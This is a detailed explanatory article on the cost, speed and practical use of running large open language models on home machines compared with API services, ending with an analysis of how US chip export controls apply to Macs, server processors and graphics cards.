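39.7 hours × 0.4 kilowatts ≈ 15.9 kilowatt-hours  
15.9 kilowatt-hours × $0.15 ≈ $2.38 per million tokens

At 13 to 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost $2 to $3 per million tokens. The total cost is $11.44 per million tokens, about four fifths of it for the hardware.

The table repeats the calculation for the other machines, all running R1. An asterisk marks an estimated price or speed. The M5 Ultra's speed is the midpoint of the 21 to 25 tokens a second expected from its memory bandwidth, and its power use is assumed to be the same as the M3 Ultra's, 170 watts. The last column is for two hours of use a day, with the machine switched off the rest of the time.

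| Machine | Price | Tokens a second | Hardware, per million | Electricity, per million | Total, nonstop | Total, two hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One EPYC 7702, early 2025 | $1,930 | 4 | $5.10 | $2.71 | $7.81 | $64 |
| The same, late 2026 | $4,500* | 4 | $11.89 | $2.71 | $14.60 | $145 |
| Carrigan's server, early 2025 | $6,000 | 7 | $9.06 | $2.38 | $11.44 | $111 |
| The same, late 2026 | $25,000* | 7 | $37.75 | $2.38 | $40.13 | $455 |
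| M3 Ultra, 512 GB, March 2025 | $9,499 | 17.5 | $5.74 | $0.40 | $6.14 | $69 |
| M5 Ultra, 512 GB, October 2026 | $22,299 | 23* | $10.25 | $0.31 | $10.56 | $123 |

The M3 Ultra cost more than Carrigan's server but only about half as much per token, because it was faster and used less than half the power. At late-2026 prices, the M5 Ultra is the cheapest of the new machines per token, even if it uses twice as much power as assumed.

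A machine used two hours a day generates a twelfth as many tokens as one that runs continuously, so its hardware costs twelve times as much per token. At that rate, Carrigan's server would generate only 55 million tokens in three years. The EPYC 7702 machine draws 60 watts when idle, so leaving it on for the other 22 hours a day would add almost $7 per million tokens to its electricity cost.

Someone with many independent jobs could roughly halve the hardware cost per token by running sixteen at once, but the machine would still have to run day and night.

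### The same models over an API

Most people who use large open models run them on someone else's hardware through an API, a service that lets their software send text to a model in a data centre and charges by the token. The table gives prices per million tokens.

| Model | Seller and terms | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (May 2025 version) | three providers, November 2026 | $0.50–0.57 | $2.15–2.29 |
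| GLM-5.3 | Doubleword, immediate answer | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| GLM-5.3 | Doubleword, answer within 24 hours | $0.70 | $2.20 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, September 2026, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, September 2026, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek, October 2026, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 |

The R1 prices come from *DeepSeek*, a page on OpenRouter, which is a marketplace that passes requests to competing providers. The GLM-5.3 prices come from Doubleword, which hosts open models and publishes its own prices. The V4-Pro prices come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, and the V4.1-Flash prices come from Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*.

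The API costs $2.15 per million tokens, which is less than the electricity for Carrigan's server, so running the server would cost more than using the API even if the hardware had been free. An M3 Ultra saves $1.75 per million tokens, excluding its purchase price, but recovering that $9,499 would take 5.4 billion tokens, or nearly ten years of nonstop generation. An M5 Ultra would need almost 17 years. At two hours of use a day, the M3 Ultra generates 46 million tokens a year, which would cost $99 through the API.

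OpenRouter lists three API providers for R1, with speeds of 19 to 43 tokens a second. The slowest is only slightly faster than an M3 Ultra Mac.

GLM-5.3 is the most favourable case for home hardware. If it runs as fast as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, an M3 Ultra Mac Studio bought in 2025 and used continuously generates a million tokens for about $6.10. Doubleword charges $4.40 for the same number with immediate responses and half that for its 24-hour service, which is the closer comparison for a Mac left running overnight.

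More efficient models also cost less to run at home, but API prices have fallen by a larger percentage. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and, according to DeepSeek (2026), uses 16 billion of them for each output token, less than half as many as R1. If Carrigan's server ran it 2.3 times as fast as R1, the cost would fall from $11.44 to about $5 per million tokens. That would be about eight times the off-peak API price, compared with about five times for R1.

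Measurements of R1 in data centres suggest that providers don't need to sell below cost, though they might be doing so to win customers. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs MI325X Performance per Dollar* compares Nvidia's GB300 system with AMD's MI325X chip at speeds of 39 to 60 tokens a second for each user. A million tokens cost $0.08 to $0.18 on the Nvidia system and $0.89 to $2.31 on the AMD chip. The test counted equal numbers of input and output tokens, so the costs double if they are assigned to output tokens alone, reaching $0.16 to $0.36 on the Nvidia system. At a price of $2.15, a provider with the Nvidia system has a large margin, while one with the older AMD chips roughly breaks even at the lowest of these speeds.

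These are costs for a very large company that owns its chips. For some configurations, SemiAnalysis counts only the chips that handle one of the two phases, which makes them look cheaper. The difference from a home machine is still very large. At 39 tokens a second, the Nvidia system was serving about 3,400 requests at once, so its cost was divided among them.

Providers can lower their costs further by making users wait. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* names this as a major reason for DeepSeek's low R1 prices in 2025, when its own service took many seconds to produce the first token.

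### What the cost per token leaves out

The calculations so far count only output, but an API also charges for input. With R1, a request in which the programming assistant reads 60,000 tokens and writes 200 costs about 3 cents over the API, nearly all of it for input. An M3 Ultra takes 7 minutes to read the prompt, and the whole request costs about 4.6 cents, including electricity, if the Mac's price is spread over three years of continuous use. The faster M5 Ultra might lower this to about 3 cents, the same as the API. Macs are therefore more competitive for reading than for writing, provided that their software uses the GPU fully and the machine is never idle. On a server CPU that needs 39 minutes to read the same prompt, the request would cost about 19 cents.

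Resale value can matter more than any other part of the cost. Someone who bought 768 gigabytes of memory for $3,400 in early 2025 may now be able to sell it for more than that. If the $22,299 Mac sells for half its price after three years, its hardware cost falls to about $5 per million tokens. But a buyer in late 2026 risks a fall in memory prices, which have crashed before. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90% From Q4 2025* (2026) warns that the manufacturers' record profits could make the next downturn "look uglier".

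Many owners also use the machine for other work. A video editer who would have bought the 96-gigabyte M5 Ultra anyway, for $6,799, spends only an additional $15,500 to run large models. Counting only that amount lowers the hardware cost in continuous use from $10.25 to $7.12 per million tokens.

An API user sends every prompt to another company. Someone who can't do that for privacy reasons has to compare the machine with other private hardware, such as a GPU server, rather than with the $2.15 that a shared service charges for R1.

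API prices and models can also change without the user's consent. Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* reported in May 2026 that V4-Pro's output price had dropped permanently from $3.48 to $0.87. By September it had risen to $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak times. On September 14, DeepSeek began sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, a smaller model. Customers paid the smaller model's lower price, but anyone who wanted V4-Pro had to find another provider or run it on their own hardware.

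## What the machines are useful for

An API is cheaper for almost everyone, so people run large models at home for other reasons, such as privacy. Whether the machines are fast enough depends on the task. A short question gets an answer in seconds to minutes, but the user can wait 15 minutes for a programming assistant that has to read 60,000 tokens.

### Waiting times

The table shows how long four machines running R1 take to write a 500-token answer, with and without 10,000 tokens of reasoning first.

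| Machine and version of R1 | Tokens a second | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One EPYC 7702, 4-bit | 4 | 2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Carrigan's server, 8-bit | 7 | 71 seconds | 24 minutes |
| M3 Ultra, 4-bit | 17.5 | 29 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Two EPYC 9355s with RTX 5090s, 4-bit | 28 | 18 seconds | 6 minutes |

Even in a data centre, the reasoning takes 4 to 9 minutes at the 19 to 43 tokens a second that OpenRouter lists for R1. Users can turn reasoning off in some newer models. spicyneuron, who describes six months with a 512-gigabyte M3 Ultra in *A Mac Studio for Local AI*, leaves reasoning off by default.

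Long prompts cause a different delay, before the first word. At 214 tokens a second, Pinggy's figure for GLM-5.2 on an M3 Ultra, a coding agent's 60,000 tokens would take nearly 5 minutes. The real wait is longer because the speed falls as the prompt grows. oMLX's *GLM-5-4bit_副本*, a benchmark record from the same kind of Mac, lists 188 tokens a second for a 1,000-token prompt but only 120 for 16,000 tokens, which took 137 seconds. Its results from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens closely fit this formula, where *L* is the length of the prompt in thousands of tokens:

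seconds ≈ 4.5 × *L* + 0.235 × *L*²

The squared term is mostly attention. For 60,000 tokens, the formula gives 270 + 846 seconds, or almost 19 minutes. This estimate is rough because 60,000 tokens is far beyond the lengths in the benchmark. If the M5 Ultra is four times as fast, as Apple claims, it would need a little under 5 minutes.

### Reusing the cache

Few people would use an agent that took 19 minutes to read every message. But each new prompt repeats the conversation so far and adds a little at the end, so if the software keeps the KV cache, the computer has to process only the addition. By the same formula, adding 2,000 tokens to the 60,000 takes about 66 seconds.

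Folsom, in *Finding my Frontier*, timed a 2-bit GLM-5 on a 512-gigabyte M3 Ultra. The coding agent OpenCode put more than 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before the first message, "hello", and the Mac took 97 seconds to process them. The next message took 0.3 seconds because only five tokens were new. Folsom also mentions first turns of 10 to 20 minutes with the same setup, so 97 seconds may not be typical.

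The cached results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. A single changed character therefore forces the computer to recalculate everything that follows, and coding agents often make such changes:

- spicyneuron found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed the order of its tool descriptions between turns. These come at the start of the prompt, so the Mac reprocessed the whole conversation every time. Sorting them into a fixed order solved the problem.
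- Claude Code also puts an attribution line at the start of each prompt. Kempner Institute's *HPC Agentic Recipes*, a guide for researchers at Harvard, recommends a setting that removes it so that a server can reuse its cache.
- Qwen 3.5's prompt format removes the model's reasoning from earlier answers, so the latest answer no longer matches the cache. spicyneuron modified Apple's MLX server to reprocess that answer while the user is still reading it.

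An owner whose agent is slow on every turn should check the cache before blaming the hardware.

### Single questions and overnight jobs

Even the servers of early 2025 are good enough for single questions if the user can wait for the model to reason. Owners lose patience below a few tokens a second. In *DeepSeek Deep Dive R1 at Home!*, someone who ran a heavily compressed R1 at 1.5 tokens a second called it "really unusable for anything meaningful" and hoped for 10 tokens a second and room for at least 64,000 tokens of text. Another participant could fit only 5,000 tokens alongside R1 in 512 gigabytes of memory, and the model's reasoning looped until the program crashed.

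The largest models run at these low speeds again. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarizes a user's post about running a 2-bit version of Kimi K3 on a server with 768 gigabytes of memory and two RTX 5090 cards. Four tokens per second is less than half the speed that R1's results on Carrigan's server would suggest, and at that rate 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 42 minutes. The report is second-hand, and better software may well raise the speed.

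Speed matters less for jobs that run overnight. *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference* describes a server with a single 16-core EPYC 9175F, 768 gigabytes of memory and a 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. It generated about 10 tokens a second without using a graphics card. The owner considers this too slow for conversation but practical for batch jobs, such as writing examples to train smaller models. One request with an 823-token prompt and a 438-token answer took 80 seconds, so the server could complete about 360 such requests in eight hours. The owner limits the model to 13 threads, which reduces speed by about 10 percent and leaves three cores free for other programs.

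A batch of hard problems is much smaller. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens, the same server finishes fewer than 30 in a night.

### Private and long documents

Letters, e-mails and drafts are usually short enough for a Mac. In the February 2026 Hacker News discussion *Anyone Using a Mac Studio for Local AI/LLM?*, the owner of a 512-gigabyte M3 Ultra says they bought it mainly to process e-mails and other personal data privately. spicyneuron has a model proofread drafts, and even the slowest model starts replying to a 7,000-token draft after about 30 seconds. The same Mac reads photographs of bills, but spicyneuron's configuration sends images to a model with only 35 billion parameters, so keeping bills private doesn't require a 512-gigabyte machine.

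Running the model at home doesn't guarantee that all data stays there, because the program that uses the model may contact other servers. For example, spicyneuron turns off Claude Code's nonessential network traffic.

Servers without a graphics card are poorly suited to long documents. The Kimi K2.5 server took 44 minutes to process 16,148 tokens. At the speed it reached with an 823-token prompt, it would have taken 12 minutes. It then generated text at only 2.4 tokens a second. A follow-up question used the cache, but the 2,048-token answer still took 15 minutes. The server's owner recommends loading a fixed summary of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens once and adding only short text after it.

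When the same server used its graphics card for attention, it processed 5,330 tokens in 41 seconds and wrote nearly 20 tokens a second. The card, a 96-gigabyte RTX PRO 6000, has far more memory than this division of work requires. By the formula above, an M3 Ultra would need over 6 minutes to process a 32,000-token document. The server that Wang and colleagues built, which streams the whole model through its graphics card, takes at most 30 seconds. Among machines with published results, only this server handles long documents at about the speed of a commercial service.

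### Coding agents

Coding agents work on these machines, but they can be very slow. Folsom first ran a 4-bit GLM-5 on Apple's MLX server. Each reply took about 20 minutes, and the model generated 0.5 tokens a second. The server didn't reuse its cache between messages. The file was also slightly larger than the 384 gigabytes macOS allows the GPU by default, and Folsom doesn't mention raising that limit. This may explain why oMLX's record shows 17 tokens a second for the same model at the same precision. Folsom switched to a 2-bit version in llama.cpp, which generated 14 tokens a second. She now considers the setup worth using, but warns that reviewing an existing codebase would be "really slow".

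spicyneuron made Claude Code usable by shortening what it sends. Its instructions and tool descriptions often exceeded 20,000 tokens. A rewritten version with only six tools needs fewer than 8,000. With a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, the first reply on the slowest model begins after roughly 90 seconds. The agent now handles conflicts between versions of code well, but spicyneuron warns that anyone who expects everything to work at the first attempt will be disappointed.

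People who use agents all day need far more capacity. In a June 2026 Hacker News discussion, *GLM-5.2*, one participant reports using more than 5 million tokens a day and doubts that a $5,000 machine producing 500,000 would be much use. Another advises comparing input tokens with prompt-processing speed and output tokens with generation speed. If nearly all of the 5 million were input, an M3 Ultra that processes 120 tokens a second would need over 11 hours without a cache. If nine tenths came from the cache, it would need a little over an hour, plus the time to generate the answers. That proportion is plausible, since SemiAnalysis reports that most of each request comes from the cache in its replays of real coding sessions. A home machine can therefore support one programmer working on one project at a time, but switching between large codebases would mean a long wait each time.

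### Several users

Sharing a machine works for two people but quickly gets worse with more. The table shows each user's speed in tokens per second, calculated from the total output in oMLX's record and in Wang and colleagues' tests.

| Simultaneous answers | 4-bit GLM-5 on an M3 Ultra | 8-bit R1 on two EPYC 9355s with graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
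| 6 | – | 5.8 |
| 8 | 5.5 | – |

spicyneuron regards the Mac as a machine for one user when it runs the larger models. A Hacker News participant with the same hardware is happier and says "a couple of" OpenCode sessions work well with GLM-4.7 or Kimi K2.5. The two accounts are compatible if the sessions are rarely busy at the same moment. A small office could share a machine for occasional questions, but eight people who all used agents would each get text at about the speed of the $2,000 server, after much longer waits for their prompts.

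### What owners and reviewers think of the price

Geerling said he could not justify the cost of the borrowed cluster of four Macs, worth nearly $40,000, but he calls a single M3 Ultra "a beast". He found the cluster's 32 tokens a second with Qwen3-235B fast enough for "vibe coding", in which a model writes programs with little human checking, though he doesn't work that way himself.

spicyneuron calculates that the price of the Mac would have paid for four years of Anthropic's $200-a-month subscription, not counting many hours of setup. The owner is proud of the machine anyway and describes it as an expensive hobby that might yet pay off.

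Readers of the Hacker News thread *How to Run DeepSeek R1 671B Locally on a $2000 EPYC Server* had the same argument in early 2025. One wrote that the server made little sense "besides privacy", because its electricity alone cost more than the API. The commenter had assumed a power draw of 1,000 watts, nearly four times what the builder measured. Others objected to the way the comment dismissed privacy, rather than to the arithmetic.

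Reviews of the M5 Ultra are also divided. TechRadar's *I analyzed 10 Apple Mac Studio M5 Ultra reviews* quotes MacStories, which called it "a dream machine for local AI agents", while Engadget thinks it is worth the extra money over the M5 Max only for the most demanding users.

### Whether a smaller model would do

Most buyers should first consider a model that fits on one or two graphics cards. In the thread about the $2,000 server, one reader recommended a used RTX 3090, then under $1,000, for models of about 33 billion parameters. Hardware Corner found the M3 Ultra more practical with models of 70 to 120 billion parameters than with DeepSeek's V3.

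R1 and its distilled versions allow a direct comparison of quality. The 2-bit R1 that Zhao and colleagues tested takes up 227 gigabytes, while the distilled 32-billion-parameter model would take up about 18 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per parameter.

| Test | 2-bit R1 | Distill-Qwen-32B, unquantized |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.8 | 72.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.9 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.4 | 57.2 |

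The large model scores 3 to 7 points higher. These gaps are approximate because DeepSeek tested the small model and Zhao and colleagues tested the large one. They are also small given that the large model's file is more than twelve times the size, although its lead is probably bigger on long or unusual tasks than on short tests like these.

These models are from early 2025, and the same comparison with 2026 models would be more useful to today's buyers. Small models have become more attractive since then. In *Viability of local models for coding*, Böckeler (2026) describes giving up on local models because the results were so disappointing, then trying again after hearing how much they had improved. Large models have improved too, but owners often run them quantized to 2 bits. Unsloth measured that the 2-bit version of GLM-5.2 picks a different token from the original model almost one time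 in five.

The difference in speed is much clearer. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3-Coder-Next at 8 bits on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The model needed 87 to 93 gigabytes, which suggests it has about 80 billion parameters. The table compares its speed, in tokens a second, with oMLX's results for the 4-bit GLM-5 on an M3 Ultra.

| Prompt length | Qwen, prompt processing | GLM-5, prompt processing | Qwen, generation | GLM-5, generation |
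|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 754 | 182 | 79 | 14 |
| 16,000 tokens | 1,802 | 120 | 74 | 13 |
| 64,000 tokens | 1,432 | – | 48 | – |

The smaller model processes a 16,000-token prompt in 9 seconds, while GLM-5 takes 137. For 64,000 tokens, the smaller model takes 46 seconds, and GLM-5 would need about 21 minutes by the formula. Part of the difference comes from the hardware, because the M5 Max has matrix units and the M3 Ultra does not. Even if newer hardware made GLM-5 four times as fast, it would still take 34 seconds to process the 16,000-token prompt.

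Smaller models also run on much cheaper machines. The top M5 Max Mac Studio costs $5,899, according to Engadget, compared with $22,299 for the 512-gigabyte M5 Ultra that Apple added in October. A dense 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per parameter, so a graphics card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second could generate up to 66 tokens a second with it.

Some owners have switched from a graphics card to a Mac and are glad they did. One participant in the February discussion replaced a PC with a 12-gigabyte graphics card with a 256-gigabyte M3 Ultra. It runs a 4-bit Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters at about 30 tokens a second, and the owner finds the answers noticeably better. The model is medium-sized, though, and this Mac has half the memory of the largest M3 Ultra.

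A buyer can also combine a small local model with a closed one. In *Asking Claude to Help Me Replace Claude*, zachoverzero suggests sending the easy 70 percent of an agent's work to a local model and the hard 30 percent to Claude. A very large home model is a poor choice for either part, because it is slower than necessary for easy tasks like renaming a function and weaker than the best closed models on the hardest problems. Buyers who are free to send the hard work to a closed model will usually be better off with a smaller machine.

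Before buying a machine, buyers can try their tasks on GLM-5.3 over an API for an afternoon, which costs very little. Running the same tasks on a small model will show whether its answers are good enough.

### Work that has to stay on the owner's machine

A large machine is easiest to justify when the task is hard and the data is confidential. A law firm or hospital that can't send files to an outside company can't pass the hard 30 percent to Claude. If a small model isn't good enough, the best one available is the largest open model that fits in memory. A GPU server in the same building would be faster but far more expensive.

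Others want a model that no company can take away. One M3 Ultra owner in the February discussion bought the machine partly because people in the owner's country are barred from some leading US models and can't always reach Chinese ones easily. Another owner uses one for security research with "abliterated" models, altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Xataka points out that online services can change overnight, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro customers learned in September 2026. Someone who needs exactly the same model for years, for instance to repeat an analysis, can't count on a provider to keep it.

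Anyone can prepare for the online versions of Kimi K3 disappearing without buying an expensive computer, by saving the complete model on a 2-terabyte drive today and renting hardware to run it if they do. But the owner of a large machine can use the model immediately, without anyone's permission and without a provider logging the prompts.

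## Where export controls draw the line

US export controls restrict sales of powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. The main rule is based on how much arithmetic a chip can do, while running a large model for one person depends mostly on memory. Macs and AMD's server processors therefore fall outside the rule, but the fastest gaming cards, which some owners add to their servers, exceed its limit. The controls apply to exports and to transfers between or within foreign countries, so they don't restrict who may own or use a machine in the United States.

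The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the chip rules in October 2022 and has revised them several times. The central entry on its control list, 3A090, covers chips. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain any chip in the upper group of 3A090.

### How the rule measures a chip

The wording of January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines total processing performance (TPP) as:

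TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, so TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, as does a chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. TPP is the total for all the processing units on the chip at their theoretical peak. If a chip can calculate at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

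The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type in nearly all advanced chips. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 5. The two measures together define an upper and a lower group:

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
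|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Without the density test, a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones. Three chips, each with a TPP of 1,600, have the same total TPP as one chip at the 4,800 limit.

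A note to the entry exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the manufacturer neither designs nor markets for data centres. A consumer chip at 4,800 or above falls under the entry, but exporters can use licence exceptions for some sales. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, requires them to notify the Bureau in advance.

Exporting the lower group to China or other listed countries requires a licence. The January 2025 text requires one for the upper group worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule behind that requirement.

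The Bureau is stricter with the factories that make and package chips. When a factory exports an advanced processor, the Bureau presumes that the chip belongs to the upper group and is meant for data centres. The factory can rebut this with a data sheet from an approved or authorised chip designer, or by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Apple says the M3 Ultra has 184 billion, so the factory would need the designer's data sheet.

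### Why the rule counts arithmetic

The Bureau of Industry and Security was mainly concerned with training. In its October 2023 revision of the controls, it argues that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve weapons and surveillance, and that China wants such models for its military (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Training processes many tokens with each parameter it reads, much as a computer does with a long prompt, so arithmetic speed is a reasonable measure of a chip's value for training.

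Total processing performance (TPP) is a poor measure of how well a home machine generates text. Nvidia's DGX Spark performs 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 1,600, nearly four times the M3 Ultra's TPP of about 420. But the M3 Ultra Mac Studio reads its memory three times as fast, so it should generate text faster with any model that fits on both.

Memory capacity doesn't affect TPP either. A Mac Studio with 96 gigabytes and one with 512 have the same TPP if they have the same chip, though only the second can hold R1. Linking machines makes no difference, because the rule applies to each chip separately. Four linked M5 Ultras count as four chips with a TPP of about 1,800 each, and a server with two processors counts as two chips.

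### Processors and Macs

For an ordinary server processor, TPP follows from the number of cores, the clock speed and the width of the vector units, which do the same calculation on many numbers at once:

TPP = cores × clock in gigahertz × vector units per core × bits per unit × 2 / 1,000

The bit length of the numbers cancels out. A 512-bit unit holds sixteen 32-bit numbers or thirty-two 16-bit ones, and the product is the same. For the 192-core EPYC 9965 in ServeTheHome's server:

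192 × 3.7 × 2 × 512 × 2 / 1,000 ≈ 1,455

This assumes that every core runs at the maximum clock speed at once, which a real processor can't sustain. At the base clock of 2.25 gigahertz, the result is about 885. The table's figures for the other AMD chips use the same formula, with maximum clock speeds. The figures for Apple and Intel are the peak number of 16-bit operations multiplied by 16.

| Chip | Inputs | TPP |
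|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9334 | 32 cores, 3.9 GHz, two 256-bit units | 128 |
| AMD EPYC 7702 | 64 cores, 3.35 GHz, two 256-bit units | 220 |
| AMD EPYC 9355 | 32 cores, 4.4 GHz, two 512-bit units | 288 |
| Apple M3 Ultra, GPU only | 26 trillion operations | 416 |
| Intel Xeon 8452Y | 74 trillion operations | 1,180 |
| AMD EPYC 9965 | 192 cores, 3.7 GHz, two 512-bit units | 1,455 |
| Apple M5 Ultra, GPU only | 112 trillion operations | 1,790 |
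| Intel Xeon 6980P | 262 trillion operations | 4,190 |

All the AMD processors are below 1,600, so they fall outside the entry whatever their density. The exemption for consumer chips doesn't cover them, because AMD designs and markets them for data centres. A future EPYC with 10 percent more cores at the same clock speed would reach 1,600 by this calculation. It would still not be controlled if its density were below 3.2, and it probably would be, because these processors use a lot of silicon.

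#### The Macs

The M3 Ultra's TPP is probably higher than 416. The rule uses the bit length that gives the highest result, and Apple's GPUs have usually done 32-bit calculations about as fast as 16-bit ones. Using 32 bits would double the GPU's TPP to about 830. The CPU and the Neural Engine, a separate part of the chip for AI calculations, would add to this. Even if the total reached 1,600, the chip's density would reach 3.2 only if it had 500 square millimetres of silicon or less. The M3 Ultra joins two large chips and is probably well above that size.

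The M5 Ultra is closer to the thresholds. Its 112 trillion operations, an estimate based on Apple's claims, give it a TPP of about 1,790. The chip would fall in the lower group if its silicon covered between about 300 and 560 square millimetres, and in the upper group if it covered less than about 300. Apple doesn't publish the area, but with 80 GPU cores and four pieces of silicon, the chip is probably larger than 560 square millimetres.

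If the CPU and Neural Engine brought the total above 2,400, the density threshold would fall to 1.6, and the chip would meet it with an area of up to 1,500 square millimetres. Whether the chip was controlled would then depend on the consumer exemption. Apple sells the Mac Studio as a desktop computer, so the exemption should apply as long as the TPP stays below 4,800. To reach that limit, the M5 Ultra would need 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 2.7 times the estimate.

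#### The Xeon that may be inside the line

The Xeon 6980P that ubergarm tested is a harder case. Intel's AMX instructions can do 1,024 16-bit operations per core in each clock cycle:

128 cores × 2.0 gigahertz × 1,024 ≈ 262 trillion operations a second  
262 × 16 ≈ 4,190

This calculation uses the base clock. The TPP exceeds 4,800 at 2.3 gigahertz or more, and the chip's maximum clock speed is much higher than that. The processor is also a data-centre product, so the consumer exemption doesn't apply. Even at the base clock, it would need more than 2,600 square millimetres of silicon to stay below the density threshold of 1.6, which is a very large area for a processor, including one made of several pieces.

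On a literal reading, the Xeon may therefore fall under 3A090. The entry covers chips with "one or more digital processing units", but its examples are GPUs, neural processors and similar chips, not general-purpose CPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the manufacturer's highest published claim for peak performance, so the result depends on what Intel advertises. The calculation doesn't determine how Intel must classify the chip, but it shows that a processor can come close to the limit without a graphics card. A home server leaves most of that capacity unused when it generates text.

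### Graphics cards

Nvidia advertises its cards' speed on "sparse" matrices, in which half the numbers are zero and the card skips them. The export rule counts only speed on dense matrices, where the card does all the calculations, so the relevant figure is half the advertised speed.

| Card | Advertised operations, trillions a second | Dense operations | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4080 | 780 | 390 | 8 | 3,120 |
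| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 660.5 | 8 | 5,284 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 |

The RTX 4080, which Chen and colleagues used to run 4-bit models, is a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800, so the exemption covers it. The other three exceed the limit. The A100, the other card Chen and colleagues tested, is a data-centre product with a TPP of 4,992.

Hybrid machines are therefore only partly outside the controls. In the server that Wang and colleagues built, 3A090 covers the two RTX 5090s but not the two EPYC processors. Under 4A090, a computer containing a chip in the upper group is itself a controlled product, so the whole server is controlled. It would not be controlled if it used an RTX 4080 instead.

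Because of the limit, Nvidia offered Chinese customers a slower card, the RTX 5090 D, advertised at 2,375 trillion operations per second. Halving that figure and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 4,750, just under the threshold.

### Where memory enters the rules

A separate paragraph of the controls, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that data-centre GPUs use. It applies to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package or stack. An ordinary DDR5-4800 chip with eight data lines delivers 4.8 gigabytes a second, so it would have to be smaller than 2.4 square millimetres for the control to apply, and real ones are many times larger.

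Apple puts the Mac's memory in the same package as the processor. The export-control paragraph excludes combined packages whose main function is processing, so it wouldn't cover a finished M5 Ultra even if the memory were fast enough to be controlled.

Bandwidth has also triggered a licence requirement for a complete processor. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to get a licence before selling China its H20 chip or any other chip with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, more than three times as much as an M5 Ultra. This was an instruction to one company, unlike the general thresholds in 3A090.

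In January 2026 the government made memory bandwidth part of its policy for reviewing licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau if a chip has:

- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The Bureau previously presumed it would refuse such applications. The bandwidth figure includes memory inside the chip's package and separate memory beside it, but excludes memory the chip reaches over a connection already counted as interconnect bandwidth.

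The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a 16-bit TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is slightly below both limits, with a 16-bit TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. An RTX 5090 is far below both, with a TPP of 6,704 and a bandwidth of about 1,800 gigabytes a second.

These limits determine how officials review a licence application, not whether a product needs a licence. Fast memory doesn't make a Mac Studio a controlled product, and a controlled card is still controlled if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

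Case-by-case review also has many conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and an independent US laboratory has to check its performance before export. For each product, the total TPP an exporter ships to China and Macau can't exceed half the total it has shipped to US customers. The applicant has to show that the exports won't delay US orders and that the buyer will prevent barred users from accessing the chips remotely. The policy covers only direct exports from the United States, and the Bureau of Industry and Security still applies a presumption of denial to shipments to China from other countries.

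Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. On its latest earnings call, the company said it had stopped selling licensed H200s there, and it has told investors not to expect revenue from China.

### The limits that still apply

A product outside 3A090 is still subject to other export rules. Macs and EPYC processors have built-in encryption, so they most likely fall under entry 5A992.c, which covers mass-market encryption products. Manufacturers publish each model's classification, though a particular configuration can differ. In the 2023 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls ordinary products in this entry only for anti-terrorism reasons. An ordinary civilian sale to China normally doesn't need a licence on those grounds, but a shipment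 to Iran or North Korea does.

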